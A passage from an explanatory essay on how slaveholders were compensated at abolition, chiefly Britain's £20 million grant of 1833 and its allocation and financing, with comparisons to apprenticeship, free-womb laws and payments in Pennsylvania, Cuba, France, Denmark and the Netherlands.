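| Condorcet, Heyrick and the American Anti-Slavery Society | Nothing | His £12, and redress for the wrong itself | The planter, or the merchant if the planter cannot pay |
| Stolen-goods rule | Nothing, but the planter can reclaim £50 from the seller | His £12 | The seller, then whoever sold to him |
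| Precedent argument | Enough to reassure other property owners | Nothing on this ground | Taxpayers |
| Kaplow's point about risk | Nothing, if the price already reflected the chance of abolition | Left open | The planter |
| Price argument | Nothing, though it may pay whatever gets the law passed | Left open | Taxpayers, for the sum agreed |

Under the entitlement argument, the planter gets his £10 back and keeps the £12, so he makes a profit. Of the rules in the table, only the stolen-goods rule applies to someone who sold enslaved people before abolition.

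The United States Supreme Court decided a very similar case, *Osborn v. Nicholson*, in 1871. In March 1861 a buyer in Arkansas had given a promissory note for $1,300 in exchange for a man whom the seller guaranteed to be a slave for life. After emancipation the buyer refused to pay, and the seller's side sued. The man who had been sold was not a party to the case. The Court ruled that the buyer still owed the money, because the guarantee covered the title on the day of the sale and not what a government might do later.

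## Britain's £20 million: how it was set, claimed and paid

The planters who had asked for £64 million in the 1820s settled in 1833 for £20 million and several more years of labour from the people they had held in slavery. In May of that year the government was still offering them only a loan.

### From a loan to a gift

In 1823 Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the abolitionists in the House of Commons, asked for gradual emancipation, and the House promised to consider the interests of private property. Very little followed for the rest of the decade. Planters, sugar merchants and their allies in Parliament formed a lobby known as the West India Interest, and many of its members owned plantations.

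At Christmas 1831 around 60,000 enslaved people in Jamaica rose against the planters. Troops and militia crushed the rising, and the authorities executed more than 300 people. Baker's *1833 Slavery Abolition Act* recounts that when reports of the reprisals reached the Commons, members called for immediate emancipation because they feared more bloodshed and a civil war in the colonies. Planters could no longer be sure that resisting abolition would preserve their property in enslaved people.

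Younger abolitionists, inspired partly by Elizabeth Heyrick, had meanwhile lost patience with gradual plans and formed the Agency Committee. At the general election of 1832 they asked candidates to pledge themselves to immediate abolition, and more than 200 who did so won seats. It was the first election since the Reform Act had abolished most of the "rotten boroughs", constituencies with hardly any voters where planters had been able to get their friends elected. The West India Interest lost seats, but the pledged members were still well short of a majority in the 658-member Commons, and any bill also had to pass the House of Lords.

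Viscount Howick, the junior minister at the Colonial Office, had dismissed the owners' claim to compensation and drawn up his own scheme for emancipation. He resigned in 1833, when Edward Smith-Stanley became Colonial Secretary and started a new plan. In May Stanley offered the planters a loan of £15 million, which ministers estimated was about ten years of their profits. The West India Interest did not want a loan, and in June Stanley replaced it with a grant of £20 million. Abolitionists then got him to shorten the planned apprenticeship from twelve years to a maximum of six.

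Some members opposed paying at all. In a speech reprinted by the history blog Bahamianology, Rigby Wason told the House that most West Indian estates were mortgaged for more than they were worth, so the money would only pay off the mortgages.

The government raised its offer by a third and changed it from a loan to a grant after the slaveholders refused it, which seems to fit the price argument much better than the entitlement argument. So does section 44 of the Act, which barred payment to owners in a colony until the Privy Council had declared that the colony had passed adequate laws to carry out abolition. But Howick's scheme never became a bill, so no vote shows whether Parliament would have freed the enslaved without compensating slaveholders, or how much longer that would have taken.

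In the preamble to the *Slavery Abolition Act, 1833*, as published in the Irish Statute Book, Parliament declared it "just and expedient" both to free the enslaved and to pay reasonable compensation. It described slaveholders as those "hitherto entitled to the Services of such Slaves", which suggests payment for lost labour. Yet the Act's formula for dividing the money used the prices at which owners had sold enslaved people.

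The government spent £48.8 million in total in 1833, according to Full Fact's *This is what we know about the government loan* (2020), so the grant came to about 41 per cent of a year's spending. Tax Justice Network (2020), a campaign group, puts the grant at about 5 per cent of the country's annual output. Full Fact estimates its modern equivalent at £2.4 billion based on prices, about £17 billion based on incomes, and more than £100 billion based on the size of the economy per person. The share of one year's spending is a better guide to what the decision meant at the time.

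### Nineteen shares

Parliament fixed the total before anyone had worked out what each colony would get. Section 45 of the Act, as the Irish Statute Book prints it, told the commissioners in charge of the fund to divide it among nineteen colonies, from Bermuda to Mauritius, as follows:

1. Take the number of enslaved people in the colony from the latest returns at the slave registry in London.
2. Find the average price at which people had been sold there over the eight years ending on 31 December 1830. Leave out any sale whose terms had affected the price, such as one in which the seller kept some right over the person.
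3. Multiply the number by the average price.
4. Divide the £20 million among the colonies in proportion to the results.

The commissioners published their division in July 1835. They valued the 311,692 enslaved people in Jamaica at an average of £44.76 each, or £13.95 million in total. In British Guiana, now Guyana, they valued 84,915 people at an average of £114.57, or £9.73 million. The valuations for all nineteen colonies added up to £45.28 million. Parliament had granted £20 million, or 44.2 per cent of that, so each colony received 44.2 per cent of its valuation. Jamaica's share was £6.16 million and British Guiana's was £4.30 million.

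| Colony | People registered | Average price | Number × price | Share of the £20 million | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaica | 311,692 | £44.76 | £13.95m | £6.16m | £19.77 |
| British Guiana | 84,915 | £114.57 | £9.73m | £4.30m | £50.60 |
| Barbados | 82,807 | £47.06 | £3.90m | £1.72m | £20.79 |
| Mauritius | 68,613 | £69.71 | £4.78m | £2.11m | £30.79 |
| Virgin Islands | 5,192 | £31.81 | £0.17m | £0.07m | £14.05 |
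| All nineteen | 780,993 | £57.98 | £45.28m | £20.00m | £25.61 |

The commissioners scaled down the values for every colony by the same fraction, so the difference between £19.77 and £50.60 comes entirely from the sale prices. Draper (2013), in *Britain’s debt to slavery*, attributes the higher prices in British Guiana to the greater productivity of its sugar and cotton plantations, while planters in Jamaica and Barbados were working exhausted soil. The price gap persisted because Parliament had banned the Atlantic slave trade in 1807 and later restricted the movement of enslaved people between colonies. In an open market, traders would have shipped people from Jamaica to British Guiana until the prices drew closer together.

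Jamaica had 40 per cent of the enslaved people but received 31 per cent of the compensation, while British Guiana had 11 per cent of the people and received 21 per cent. Owners in the Bahamas received about £13 per enslaved person and were outraged at how little this was compared with payments in other colonies. These differences were consistent with the aim of replacing what each owner had lost. A fund to compensate the enslaved would have had no reason to pay a man in Demerara two and a half times as much as a man in Kingston, except for harder work.

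The choice of years also helped some owners, because Parliament stopped at the end of 1830 and so left out the sales that followed the Jamaican rising, when buyers had most reason to fear abolition. Someone who bought at a price lowered by that fear in 1832 received compensation based on the older average. If he had paid £20 for a man in Jamaica, he could get nearly all of it back and still have the man's labour as an apprentice. This was the kind of windfall that Louis Kaplow predicts in his argument about legal change, though it was small because Parliament offered less than half the average price.

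Blackstone's rule required full compensation, which would have cost £45 million by the commissioners' calculations. Owners received less than half of that in money, and Parliament expected apprenticeship to make up part of the rest.

### A claim for 331 people

The Alves family claimed compensation for 331 enslaved people on Rose Hall, a sugar estate in Berbice, in the east of British Guiana. The steps their claim had to go through show how officials turned a colony's share of the compensation into a payment to one person.

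Section 33 of the Act created a board of at least five Commissioners of Arbitration, usually called the Slave Compensation Commission, and section 39 charged its expenses to the £20 million. The commissioners sat in Whitehall and relied on local valuers in each colony. They started with the slave registers, which Parliament had required since 1819 so that owners could not pass off smuggled captives as people they already held. Owners could claim for people they had properly registered, and for babies born between the last registration and 1 August 1834 if they listed each child's name and age and the mother's name.

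The next document was a return of the people on the estate, on a form that the commissioners printed in The Gazette, the government's official newspaper. It had no space for the names of adults. Two valuers entered the number of men and women in each class, put a value on them in sterling, and swore that the return was accurate. The form had three main divisions:

- "Praedial attached" meant people who worked in agriculture, or in making sugar and other produce, on their owner's land.
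- "Praedial unattached" meant people who did the same work on somebody else's land.
- "Non-praedial" covered everyone else, including domestic servants, craftsmen in towns, and people who worked on wharves and ships.

Within the two agricultural divisions, valuers classed enslaved people as head people, tradesmen, inferior tradesmen, field labourers or inferior field labourers. Children under six formed a separate category, as did the "aged, diseased, or otherwise non-effective".

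The commissioners used the valuers' returns to set a rate for each class in each colony. To calculate an owner's award, they multiplied the number of people in each class by its rate and added the results. Using separate rates made little difference to the award for a large plantation, as two examples from Draper's *The Price of Emancipation* show. For two other estates in British Guiana, John Beckles Hyndman received £24,157 for 464 people and £17,386 for 327, or about £52 and £53 a person, slightly above the colony's average. At the average rate, the award for the 331 people at Rose Hall would have been about £16,750.

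An owner could gain by listing a field labourer in a class with a higher compensation rate. According to the National Archives' *The 1833 Abolition of Slavery Act and compensation claims*, the difference between the claims and the reality on the estates may have been huge. Such cheating cost the Treasury nothing, because Parliament had fixed the total and the commissioners had fixed each colony's share. An owner who exaggerated took money from other owners in his colony, which gave them some reason to watch him.

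Claimants then filed a claim form, on which they had to state whether they were claiming as outright owner, tenant for life, mortgagee, trustee, executor, guardian, receiver or in another listed capacity. Several people could have a lawful interest in the same enslaved person, and any of them could enter a counterclaim. The London merchants Barkly Davidson did so at Rose Hall, where they held a mortgage over the estate and the enslaved people on it, and they received most of the compensation.

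A lender's claim could come ahead of an owner's, as with the planter and merchant in the earlier example of a purchase on credit. John Peterson, the president of St Vincent's council, complained that the compensation would not cover mortgaged estates, let alone the wages that owners would later have to pay. Wason had predicted much the same in the Commons, but he thought it a reason to pay nothing.

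The commissioners settled most disputes themselves. If claimants were already fighting over the estate in the Court of Chancery or a colonial court, the money stayed in an account at the Bank of England until the judges decided. The commissioners kept separate lists for uncontested awards, contested awards, money transferred to the courts and money that owners had forfeited, according to Caribbean Family History's *Allocation of Compensation*.

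*The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022) describes how an award was paid. The commissioners issued a certificate, the Secretary of State for War and the Colonies approved it, and the Treasury sent a warrant to the National Debt Office in the City of London. The owner or an agent collected a second certificate there and took it to the nearby Bank of England, which paid. Awards earned interest from 1 August 1834, so owners did not lose by the delay.

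The owner, the lender, the valuers and the courts all took part in this procedure, but the 331 people at Rose Hall could not claim, give evidence or object to the class a valuer had put them in.

### Borrowing the money

The Treasury did not have £20 million to spare, so section 24 of the Act, also in the Irish Statute Book, allowed it to borrow the money by issuing "redeemable perpetual annuities". An investor who bought one lent the government money and received interest every year. The government could redeem the annuity by repaying the loan whenever it chose, but it had no deadline for doing so. Until then, the holder could sell the annuity to someone else. Britain had financed its wars this way for more than a century.

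Two years passed before the commissioners were ready to pay. In August 1835 the Treasury contracted for a loan of £15 million. Parliament recorded the loan in an Act of 31 August, which pdavis.nl's *Legislation on the slave trade* reproduces. The bankers Nathan Mayer Rothschild and Moses Montefiore led the syndicate that took up the loan. They underwrote three new issues of government securities, guaranteeing the Treasury its money, and could then sell the securities to other investors. Draper told the Tax Justice Network that nobody knows how much the two men kept and how much they passed on. In 2018 the network asked the Debt Management Office and the Bank of England, but neither had the terms of the loan or the names of the institutions involved.

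Rothschild and Montefiore advanced the money for abolition, but taxpayers bore the lasting cost, paying interest to the two lenders or to whoever bought the securities from them. Section 32 charged the interest to the Consolidated Fund, the general account into which tax revenue went.

The Treasury paid the remaining £5 million in government stock. It issued more of the existing 3.5 per cent Reduced Annuities directly to claimants, which cost about £175,000 a year in interest. Whether owners received cash or stock depended mostly on where they had held people. Jamaica and British Guiana were among the first colonies to qualify, so most owners there received cash from the loan. Owners generally received stock in Barbados and the Virgin Islands, whose assemblies were slow to pass the laws Parliament required, and in the Cape of Good Hope and Mauritius, where the Act took effect later because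 of their distance from London.

### Who was paid

In 1838 the commissioners sent the House of Commons a list, about 300 pages long, of where the money had gone. Each entry gives a date, a claim number, the name of the person paid, the number of enslaved people and the sum, according to Our Migration Story's *Slavery and the African diaspora*. For decades historians picked out striking names from the list, but without computers they could not say how typical those people were.

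A team at University College London, including Catherine Hall, Nicholas Draper and Keith McClelland, entered the whole list into a database, now called Legacies of British Slavery. They added the commission's own files, wills, slave registers and newspapers. McClelland (2020), in *Legacies of British Slave-ownership, 1760-1880*, says the hardest part of the work was following one person through all these records. The team gave each individual a unique number and merged entries under the same name when they turned out to be the same person. They found about 47,000 people who had made claims. A later phase, which went back to the 1760s, added about 20,000 more owners.

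The figure of 47,000 counts claimants, not the slaveholders whom the state paid. Some claimants lost to a rival. Trustees and executors claimed for others, including children and married women, whose property usually passed under their husbands' control. Only individuals could claim, so the partners in a merchant house appear under their own names rather than the firm's.

About 2,900 of the 47,000 claimants were absentees, owners who lived in Britain on the income from colonial estates. According to the historians Shepherd and Reid's summary of the London team's findings, half of the £20 million stayed in Britain with about 3,000 people and the other half went to planters in the colonies. On those figures, the average claimant in Britain received more than £3,000, while the average claimant in the colonies received more than £200. Both averages are rough because they include claimants who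 received nothing.

The concentration was even greater in British Guiana. Draper counts about 3,500 owners and mortgage holders there, most of them resident in the colony and many of whom held only a few people. The 350 absentees owned 70 per cent of the enslaved. The twelve largest awards anywhere, and 96 of the largest hundred, were for people enslaved in British Guiana. The largest went to James Blair, a member of Parliament, for 1,598 people on his Blairmont estate. Another MP, John Stewart, received almost £22,500 for the people on Annandale. Stewart was the son of a slaveholder and a woman named Mary Duncan, and Draper thinks he was almost certainly the first person of colour elected to the Commons.

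Women were prominent among the smaller owners, especially in the Caribbean. Widows and single women could hold property in their own names, and a father or husband with no land to leave might provide for them with a few enslaved people to hire out. A review of Draper's book by Resident Judge (2012), a history blog, notes that the humble widow living on such an income came to represent small owners in general. This image helped the West India Interest, because it was harder to refuse money to her than to James Blair. But compensation depended on the number of people held, so very little of the total went to women like her.

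Historians used to regard the merchants as almost accidental slaveholders, who had lent money to planters and ended up with the estates when the planters defaulted. Draper accepts this for the older sugar colonies, but he finds that some merchants chose to invest in slavery in British Guiana during its last years. Nine of the ten British merchants who received the most compensation had interests there, among them John Gladstone, father of the future prime minister. These men had invested after the ban on the slave trade, and some of them after the Commons resolution of 1823, so they had the weakest case of all the claimants for saying that abolition had surprised them.

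Draper found that between 5 and 10 per cent of Britain's elites appeared in the compensation records, depending on the definition of elite. The figure includes trustees and executors, who had no money of their own at stake. Even so, it means that many of the people who governed Britain either stood to gain from the grant or had relatives and friends who did. Hall, Draper and colleagues (2014) add in the *Introduction* to their book on the database that Scots were heavily over-represented among the absentees, and that very few people were found to have given up either slaveholding or the compensation.

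The records omit people who had profited from slavery but sold out before 1 August 1834, because the commissioners paid whoever held title on that date. Hall and colleagues give the example of the Thellussons, a family of Huguenot financiers who had been slaveholders in earlier generations but had sold out by the 1830s. They are a real counterpart to Thomas Piketty's hypothetical planter who sells in time.

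### Who collected

Michael Anson of the Bank of England and Michael Bennett of the University of Sheffield studied who collected the compensation at the Bank. They used the ledgers of the Slave Compensation Account, which the government opened in October 1836 to compensate slave owners in Mauritius, the Cape and the Virgin Islands with stock. Volunteers at the Bank transcribed the date, name, transaction number and amount of each entry. Anson and Bennett checked the transcriptions against the originals and added a second account that held disputed awards. The resulting dataset contains about 13,500 transactions covering £3.4 million.

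Anson and Bennett then used the Bank's other ledgers to see how long each person who had withdrawn stock kept it. The compensation ledgers name only the people who collected the compensation, not the slaveholders, so for the Virgin Islands they matched 219 payments to the National Debt Office's records, which name the slaveholders.

Most awards were small. The average payment across the two accounts was £256, and almost half the payments were for less than £100. But 51 were for more than £5,000, nearly all of them for Mauritius. The largest was £14,466, for 474 people whom Charles Millien had held there.

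Like most other owners, Millien did not collect it himself. Owners in Cape Town or Port Louis would have faced a long and costly voyage to London, so they gave someone there power of attorney. Seven agents who each handled more than 500 payments collected £1.88 million between them, over half of the main account. They were partners in London banks and merchant houses that already traded with the colonies concerned. Robert Barclay junior, whose firm was in the Mauritian sugar trade, collected the most, £516,831.

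Most of the 260 people who appeared only once in the account were agents too, probably doing a favour for a relative or friend. Anson and Bennett had expected them to be slaveholders collecting their own money. In the Virgin Islands sample, owners collected only 10 of the 219 payments in person, and even those owners were acting as agents for other people. Historians had thought that mainly the largest owners used agents. Elizabeth Christina Rowles of Cape Town, who had held four people, travelled to London and collected fourteen awards there in the summer of 1837, some for herself and the rest for others.

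Agents made money in two ways. Some collected the stock, sold it and sent the owner the proceeds, less a commission that usually ran from 2 to 5 per cent. Others bought the claim in advance for cash, at a discount, and kept whatever the Bank later paid. Henry David Blyth, who collected 1,302 awards worth £336,898, mostly for Mauritian planters, reportedly earned his firm £25,000, more than 7 per cent of the total. His brother sat on the commission in Mauritius that decided how many people each claimant legally owned.

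Sir John Rae Reid collected 936 awards worth £310,633, and his firm received about £17,894 for 1,229 enslaved people on its own plantations in the Virgin Islands. He was also deputy governor of the Bank of England from 1837 and governor from 1839, while the Bank was paying out the stock.

Few recipients kept their stock. Anson and Bennett followed the 141 people who collected stock in August 1837, the busiest month. All but one, Rowles, had sold out by 1840, most within a couple of days of collecting. The buyers were usually jobbers, dealers on the London Stock Exchange who bought securities to resell. Anson and Bennett presume that owners needed cash to pay creditors and hire workers, but the ledgers do not record why they sold.

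The main account covers only 17 per cent of the £20 million, and most of the owners it paid lived thousands of miles from London. Jamaica and British Guiana had many more absentee owners, who could reach the Bank more easily. But owners could collect from either fund only at the Bank, so those who lived in these two colonies also had to sail to London or use an agent.

### What ended in 2015

The Treasury has said that British taxpayers finished paying off this debt only in 2015. Many people have taken this to mean that the country spent 180 years paying instalments on a single loan, or even that slaveholders' families were still receiving money.

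Perpetual annuities have no schedule for repaying the principal. At 3 per cent, the government pays £3 a year on every £100 it has borrowed, so after 34 years it has paid more than £100 in interest and still owes the original £100. It could have redeemed a small loan after ten years or left it in place for centuries, as it did with some of its war debts. The debt's long life therefore does not show that it was large or that the government was repaying it in instalments.

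From time to time the government replaced old securities with new ones, usually at a lower rate of interest. In 1844 it converted the 3.5 per cent stock in which it had paid owners in Barbados and Mauritius. According to Full Fact, whatever remained of the slavery debt in 1927 went into a new gilt, or government bond, that the Treasury could not redeem before 1957. The Treasury redeemed that bond in 2015. At each conversion before 1927, investors could take their money instead of the new security, and the Treasury has no record of how many did. It also does not know how much of the borrowing for the £20 million was still outstanding in 1927, so the amount it repaid in 2015 could have been a large part of the original sum or almost none of it.

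In 2015 the government redeemed a bond into which it had folded what was left of the compensation debt. Until then, taxpayers had paid interest on that remainder, whatever its size. Shepherd and Reid point out that these taxpayers included hundreds of thousands of Jamaicans and other Caribbean people whose ancestors the British had enslaved. The bondholders repaid in 2015 were ordinary investors, not necessarily connected to anyone who had filed a claim in 1834.

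## Payment in labour, and who else bore the cost

Britain compensated its slaveholders partly in labour, through apprenticeship, and several other legislatures paid in labour alone. Those legislatures needed no loan or new tax, because the people they were freeing covered the cost by continuing to work without wages.

Delayed emancipation of this kind was the most common form in the Americas, according to *Institutional change* (Engerman, 2012). Five northern American states passed free-womb laws between 1780 and 1804. Eight South American countries followed between 1813 and 1842, then Spain in 1870 and Brazil in 1871. The children covered by these laws owed between 18 and 30 years of work, during which the mother's owner could hire them out. People already enslaved often waited decades for a second law to free them. Argentina, for example, freed newborn children in 1813 and everyone else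 in 1853.

### Pennsylvania's twenty-eight years

Pennsylvania passed the first of the American free-womb laws on 1 March 1780. PHMC's *An Act for the Gradual Abolition of Slavery*, a history by the state's museum commission, gives the vote as 34 to 21 and ranks the law as the most conservative of its kind. In the preamble to the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *An Act for the Gradual Abolition of Slavery*, members gave thanks for their escape from British tyranny and rejoiced that they could extend "a portion of that freedom" to others.

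During a child's twenty-eight years of service, the mother's owner could punish the child as he could an indentured servant bound for four years. When the service ended, he owed the child the same freedom dues, such as the tools of a trade. If he did not want the child, he could give up his claim, and the overseers of the poor would then bind the child to somebody else for a term that could also last until the age of twenty-eight.

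Anyone born before the law passed stayed a slave for life if their owner registered them by 1 November 1780. A girl born in February 1780 could die a slave, while a sister born the next year would go free in 1809. Owners who missed the deadline lost their title, which freed some people at once. The assembly also capped most other contracts of service with Black adults at seven years, so that nobody could bring workers into the state on indentures lasting most of their lives.

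Some owners thought even this law went too far. In 1781 a new legislature considered a bill to repeal or weaken it, which failed partly because Black Pennsylvanians petitioned against it. The historian Paul Finkelman, who describes this in Milestone Documents' *Pennsylvania*, admires the law as a pioneering effort but thinks that twenty-eight years of service was far too long and that masters profited too much from it.

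### What a child cost and repaid

Owners defended the twenty-eight-year term as repayment for the expense of raising a child who would then go free. Suppose a child costs the owner £4 a year more than he or she produces until the age of ten. From ten to eighteen the child's work brings in £3 a year more than the keep, and from eighteen to twenty-eight, £10 a year more.

| Age | Owner's gain or loss per year | Total | Total valued at the child's birth, at 6 per cent interest |
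|---|---|---|---|
| Birth to 10 | −£4 | −£40 | −£29.4 |
| 10 to 18 | +£3 | +£24 | +£10.4 |
| 18 to 28 | +£10 | +£100 | +£25.8 |
| All 28 years | | +£84 | +£6.8 |

The last column is the fairer test, since the owner spends his money early and gets it back late. On these invented figures, he recovers everything, with interest, by the time the servant is about twenty-five, and the last three years are profit. If the assembly had set the age of freedom at twenty-one, he would have ended nearly £10 short. The example leaves out children who died young, whose upkeep the owner never recovered.

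The owner lost the servant's labour after the age of twenty-eight and his claim to the servant's descendants. But none of these children had been born when the law passed, so his only immediate loss was that a woman who might bear them would sell for less.

### Philanthropy at bargain prices

The economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman measured that loss in work they published in 1974, including the article *Philanthropy at Bargain Prices*. They began with the price of an enslaved man, treating it as the sum of what he would earn for his owner each year beyond his keep, reduced for the chance that he would die before earning it and for the interest the buyer could have earned elsewhere. For a woman, they added the value to the owner of the children she was likely to have.

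A free-womb law did not reduce the value of a woman's own labour to her owner, only the value of the children she might bear. Fogel and Engerman found that childbearing accounted for about 13 per cent of a woman's price at the age of twenty and nothing by fifty, with an average near 10 per cent. Women accounted for about 43 per cent of the value of all enslaved people. Fogel and Engerman also estimated that a child had repaid the cost of his upbringing by about the age of twenty-six. If a law freed children at that age, a newborn was worth nothing to the owner, who therefore lost the whole childbearing part of the mother's price. Across all slaveholders, that loss was 10 per cent of 43 per cent, or about 4.3 per cent of the total value of the people they held.

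The actual laws set different ages. Estimates by this method put the owners' loss at 3.7 per cent in Pennsylvania, 4.3 per cent in New York and 6.2 per cent in New Jersey, where the terms of service were shortest. Owners kept the other 94 to 96 per cent because enslaved adults worked until they died or a later law freed them, and the children worked into their twenties. A similar law for the whole United States in 1860 would have cost about 1 per cent of that year's national output.

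These percentages are less certain than they look, because the break-even age comes from the Old South around 1850 and nobody has shown that a boy on a Pennsylvania farm in 1790 repaid the cost of raising him at the same rate. Fogel and Engerman suspected that the true loss was even smaller. Traders were still importing captives, which held prices down, so raising a child may have brought the owner no profit even before the laws passed, in which case a law that freed children at twenty-six caused him no loss.

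A master who would lose a servant at twenty-eight had less reason to care about the servant's health at forty, and could work him harder and feed him worse. He could also break the law and sell him south, where he would remain enslaved. Between 1790 and 1810 New York's Black population, slave and free, grew by about 25 per cent a decade. In the following decade it fell by 2 per cent, while the country's Black population grew by 29 per cent. Slave prices were rising sharply in the South at the time, and sales across state lines are the most likely explanation for the fall.

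Other errors could bias the estimate in the opposite direction. An owner received the full twenty-eight years of labour only if the servant stayed, and the method does not account for people who ran away or negotiated an early release. It also misses any fall in prices before a law passed, caused by buyers expecting it.

Fogel and Engerman measured how much of the owners' capital enslaved people repaid through their labour. This is the right way to ask whether owners lost by abolition, but it is a poor measure of what enslaved people lost. A woman freed at twenty-eight rather than eighteen lost ten years of freedom, and the price a farmer would have paid for her work does not measure what those years were worth to her.

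### Apprenticeship in the British colonies

In Britain's colonies, people already alive owed labour, as well as those not yet born. On 1 August 1834 every registered slave aged six or over became an "apprenticed labourer", and younger children went free. Only Antigua and Bermuda dispensed with apprenticeship. Section 2 of the Slavery Abolition Act, as published in the Irish Statute Book, gave the apprentice's labour to whoever would have been entitled to it if slavery had continued.

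Field workers had to serve until 1 August 1840, for at most 45 hours a week. Other workers had to serve until 1 August 1838, and the 45-hour limit in section 5 did not cover them. A planter who gave field workers land to grow food instead of feeding them had to deduct the time they needed to farm it from the 45 hours. The historian Padraic Scanlan puts the unpaid week at 40½ hours in EuropeNow's *Damon’s Case and the Meaning of British Antislavery*, probably because of this deduction. At 40½ hours a week, each field worker's unpaid labour came to more than 12,600 hours over six years.

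Apprentices had to work unpaid for part of the week and could sell the rest of their time. King's Collections' *Emancipation* describes the unpaid part as three-quarters of the working week and adds that apprentices who saved enough from their earnings in the other quarter could buy their release at any time. That money went to the former owner, who could already claim compensation from the Treasury for the same person.

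Discipline passed from the overseer to the state. Under slavery, a driver might strike someone who worked too slowly. Apprenticeship made "indolence" and "neglect of work" offences, and a special magistrate recruited under the Act decided how much work was enough and what the punishment should be. Magistrates could not lengthen an apprenticeship as a penalty, except in cases that Parliament named, but section 20 allowed them to order up to fifteen extra hours of work a week for the employer, for a total of up to sixty. Courts could also have apprentices imprisoned or flogged.

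Many of the new apprentices did not believe this could be the law. In the first days of August 1834 Thomas Coleman, a special magistrate in British Guiana, spent two hours explaining it on three sugar estates. Workers on a fourth, Coffee Grove, told him they would give two hours a day unpaid to cover their food and rent, which they thought was ample, and would do more only for wages. They had heard that Britain had voted £20 million, and they thought this was the price of their freedom.

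On 9 August Damon, an apprentice from Richmond plantation, raised a flag in the parish churchyard with other unarmed apprentices. The rector guessed that as many as a thousand people joined them. They refused to go back to work without wages and asked to see the governor, who came with soldiers and told them that apprenticeship really was imperial law. The apprentices went home. A court then convicted the leaders of having "illegally declared and asserted and insisted that they were free". The authorities hanged Damon, transported four others, and sentenced thirty-two to flogging or prison before the governor offered them a pardon. Charles Bean, who had owned Damon, later claimed more than £16,800 in compensation.

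Apprenticeship ended two years early for field workers. Abolitionists in Britain were calling it slavery under another name, and in 1838 Parliament passed a further Act to protect apprentices (reproduced by pdavis.nl), which allowed proclamations to regulate their hours. Planters already complained that the system was an unfair burden on their estates. Domestic servants and craftsmen were due to go free on 1 August 1838, and holding field workers on the same estates for two more years would have meant more supervision from London and probably more resistance. Scanlan blames the system's collapse on the obstinacy of the older colonies' legislatures, above all Jamaica's.

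The colonial assemblies passed the laws that ended apprenticeship. The Barbados assembly discharged all field apprentices on 1 August 1838, in an act summarised in Laws of Enslavement and Freedom in the Anglo-Atlantic World. Estates could not evict them before November, except for misconduct, and had to keep feeding and clothing the infirm.

### What the apprentices' labour was worth

Fogel and Engerman also applied their method to Britain, estimating that the £20 million covered roughly half the value of the enslaved people and that the labour due under apprenticeship was worth nearly as much. On that estimate, owners stood to recover almost the full value, with taxpayers and the enslaved people each bearing about half the cost.

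Six years of work could be worth half as much as a lifetime's, because buyers value early income more than later income. If a worker will bring in the same amount beyond his keep every year for twenty-five years, and a buyer wants a 10 per cent annual return, the first six years account for 48 per cent of what the buyer will pay. Added to the 44 per cent that owners received in money, that makes 92 per cent.

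The result depends on the assumptions. If the buyer would accept 5 per cent interest, the six years are worth only 36 per cent of the price. More important, owners got only four years of labour, worth 35 per cent of the price at the higher rate. If field workers also gave only three-quarters of their former hours, the figure drops to about 26 per cent, and it is lower still where the employer went on feeding them for the whole week. On this reckoning, owners recovered about 70 per cent of the value through money and labour together.

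Parliament therefore offered owners nearly full payment in 1833, but they received less. The apprentices' unpaid labour was still worth more than half of what British taxpayers paid, and no scheme compensated the apprentices for it.

### Cuba's patronato

Spain compensated slaveholders in Cuba entirely in labour. A law of 1870 had freed newborn children and the old. In February 1880 a second law abolished slavery in name and replaced it with the *patronato*, or patronage. The owner became a patron, and the enslaved person became a *patrocinado* who owed him eight more years of work. The patron could transfer his right to this work to someone else, much as he could previously have sold the person.

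Unlike British apprentices, adult patrocinados received a wage, but at one to three pesos a month it was a small fraction of what free labourers earned. Patrons were to release a quarter of them each year from 1885, the oldest first, so that the last would go free in 1888.

Patrocinados shortened the schedule themselves. Some complained to local boards about their patrons, and a patron who failed to pay the monthly wage could lose his claim. Others bought out their remaining years or reached agreements with their patrons. Cuba had about 200,000 enslaved people in 1877, but only about 25,000 people were still under the patronato in 1886. By then it was worth little to most patrons, and Spain ended it that year, two years early, at no cost to the government.

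### Money from other treasuries

Like Britain before them, France, Denmark, the Netherlands and Spain (in Puerto Rico) paid owners in money. Beauvois, in *Compensation as a Driving Force for Abolition*, converts the totals into pounds and lists the years of forced labour each government set and the years people actually served. The sums per person below are rough, because they divide rounded totals by counts that do not always match the number freed. The Danish figure uses a population count from 1835. The Dutch figures convert the flat rates the government paid.

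| Place and year of abolition | Money per enslaved person | Source of the money | Labour owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, 1780 | None | None | Children born afterwards until 28, others for life |
| British colonies, 1834 | £25.61 | British government borrowing | 4 to 6 years set, 4 served |
| French colonies, 1848 | About £20 | French treasury, mostly in bonds | None |
| Danish colonies, 1848 | About £7 | Danish treasury | 12 years set, 1 served |
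| Suriname, 1863 | About £25 | Dutch treasury, with revenue from Java | 10 years |
| Dutch Caribbean islands, 1863 | About £17 in most cases | Dutch treasury, with revenue from Java | None |
| Puerto Rico, 1873 | About £47 | The island's own budget | 3 years |
| Cuba, 1880 | None | None | 8 years set, 6 served |
| Brazil, 1888 | None | None | None, though children born after 1871 had owed work until 21 |

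France's provisional government decreed abolition in 1848 but left the question of an indemnity to the National Assembly, which settled it in the law of 30 April 1849. Owners received 6 million francs in cash and bonds with a face value of 120 million francs, which paid 5 per cent interest, or 6 million francs a year. The state held back an eighth of the bonds to found banks in Martinique, Guadeloupe and Réunion, which lent mainly to planters.

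Mathiasin thinks slavery still largely determines how land is distributed in the former colonies, and he connects this distribution with the decision to pay only the owners. The repeal of the law in 2017 recovered none of the money.

Events in Denmark's Caribbean islands happened in the same order. In 1847 the king decreed that newborn children would be free at once and everyone else after twelve years. The following July thousands of enslaved people on St Croix marched on the town of Frederiksted, and the governor declared them all free immediately. Denmark voted compensation only in 1853. Meanwhile, an ordinance of 1849 bound estate workers to yearly contracts, so planters kept much of their labour force.

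The French and Danish payments are hard to explain as the price of abolition, since slavery had already ended when legislators approved them. The promise of an indemnity may have made French planters less inclined to resist. But in the Danish case the uprising had forced abolition, and the payment looks much more like a debt that politicians thought they owed to property holders.

The Dutch government did not abolish slavery until 1863, when it paid slaveholders 300 guilders for each person in Suriname and 200 for most of those on its Caribbean islands. Freed people in Suriname then had to spend ten years under state supervision, and those between fifteen and sixty had to sign labour contracts, usually with a plantation. They received wages and could choose their employer, so the burden was milder than British apprenticeship, though it lasted longer.

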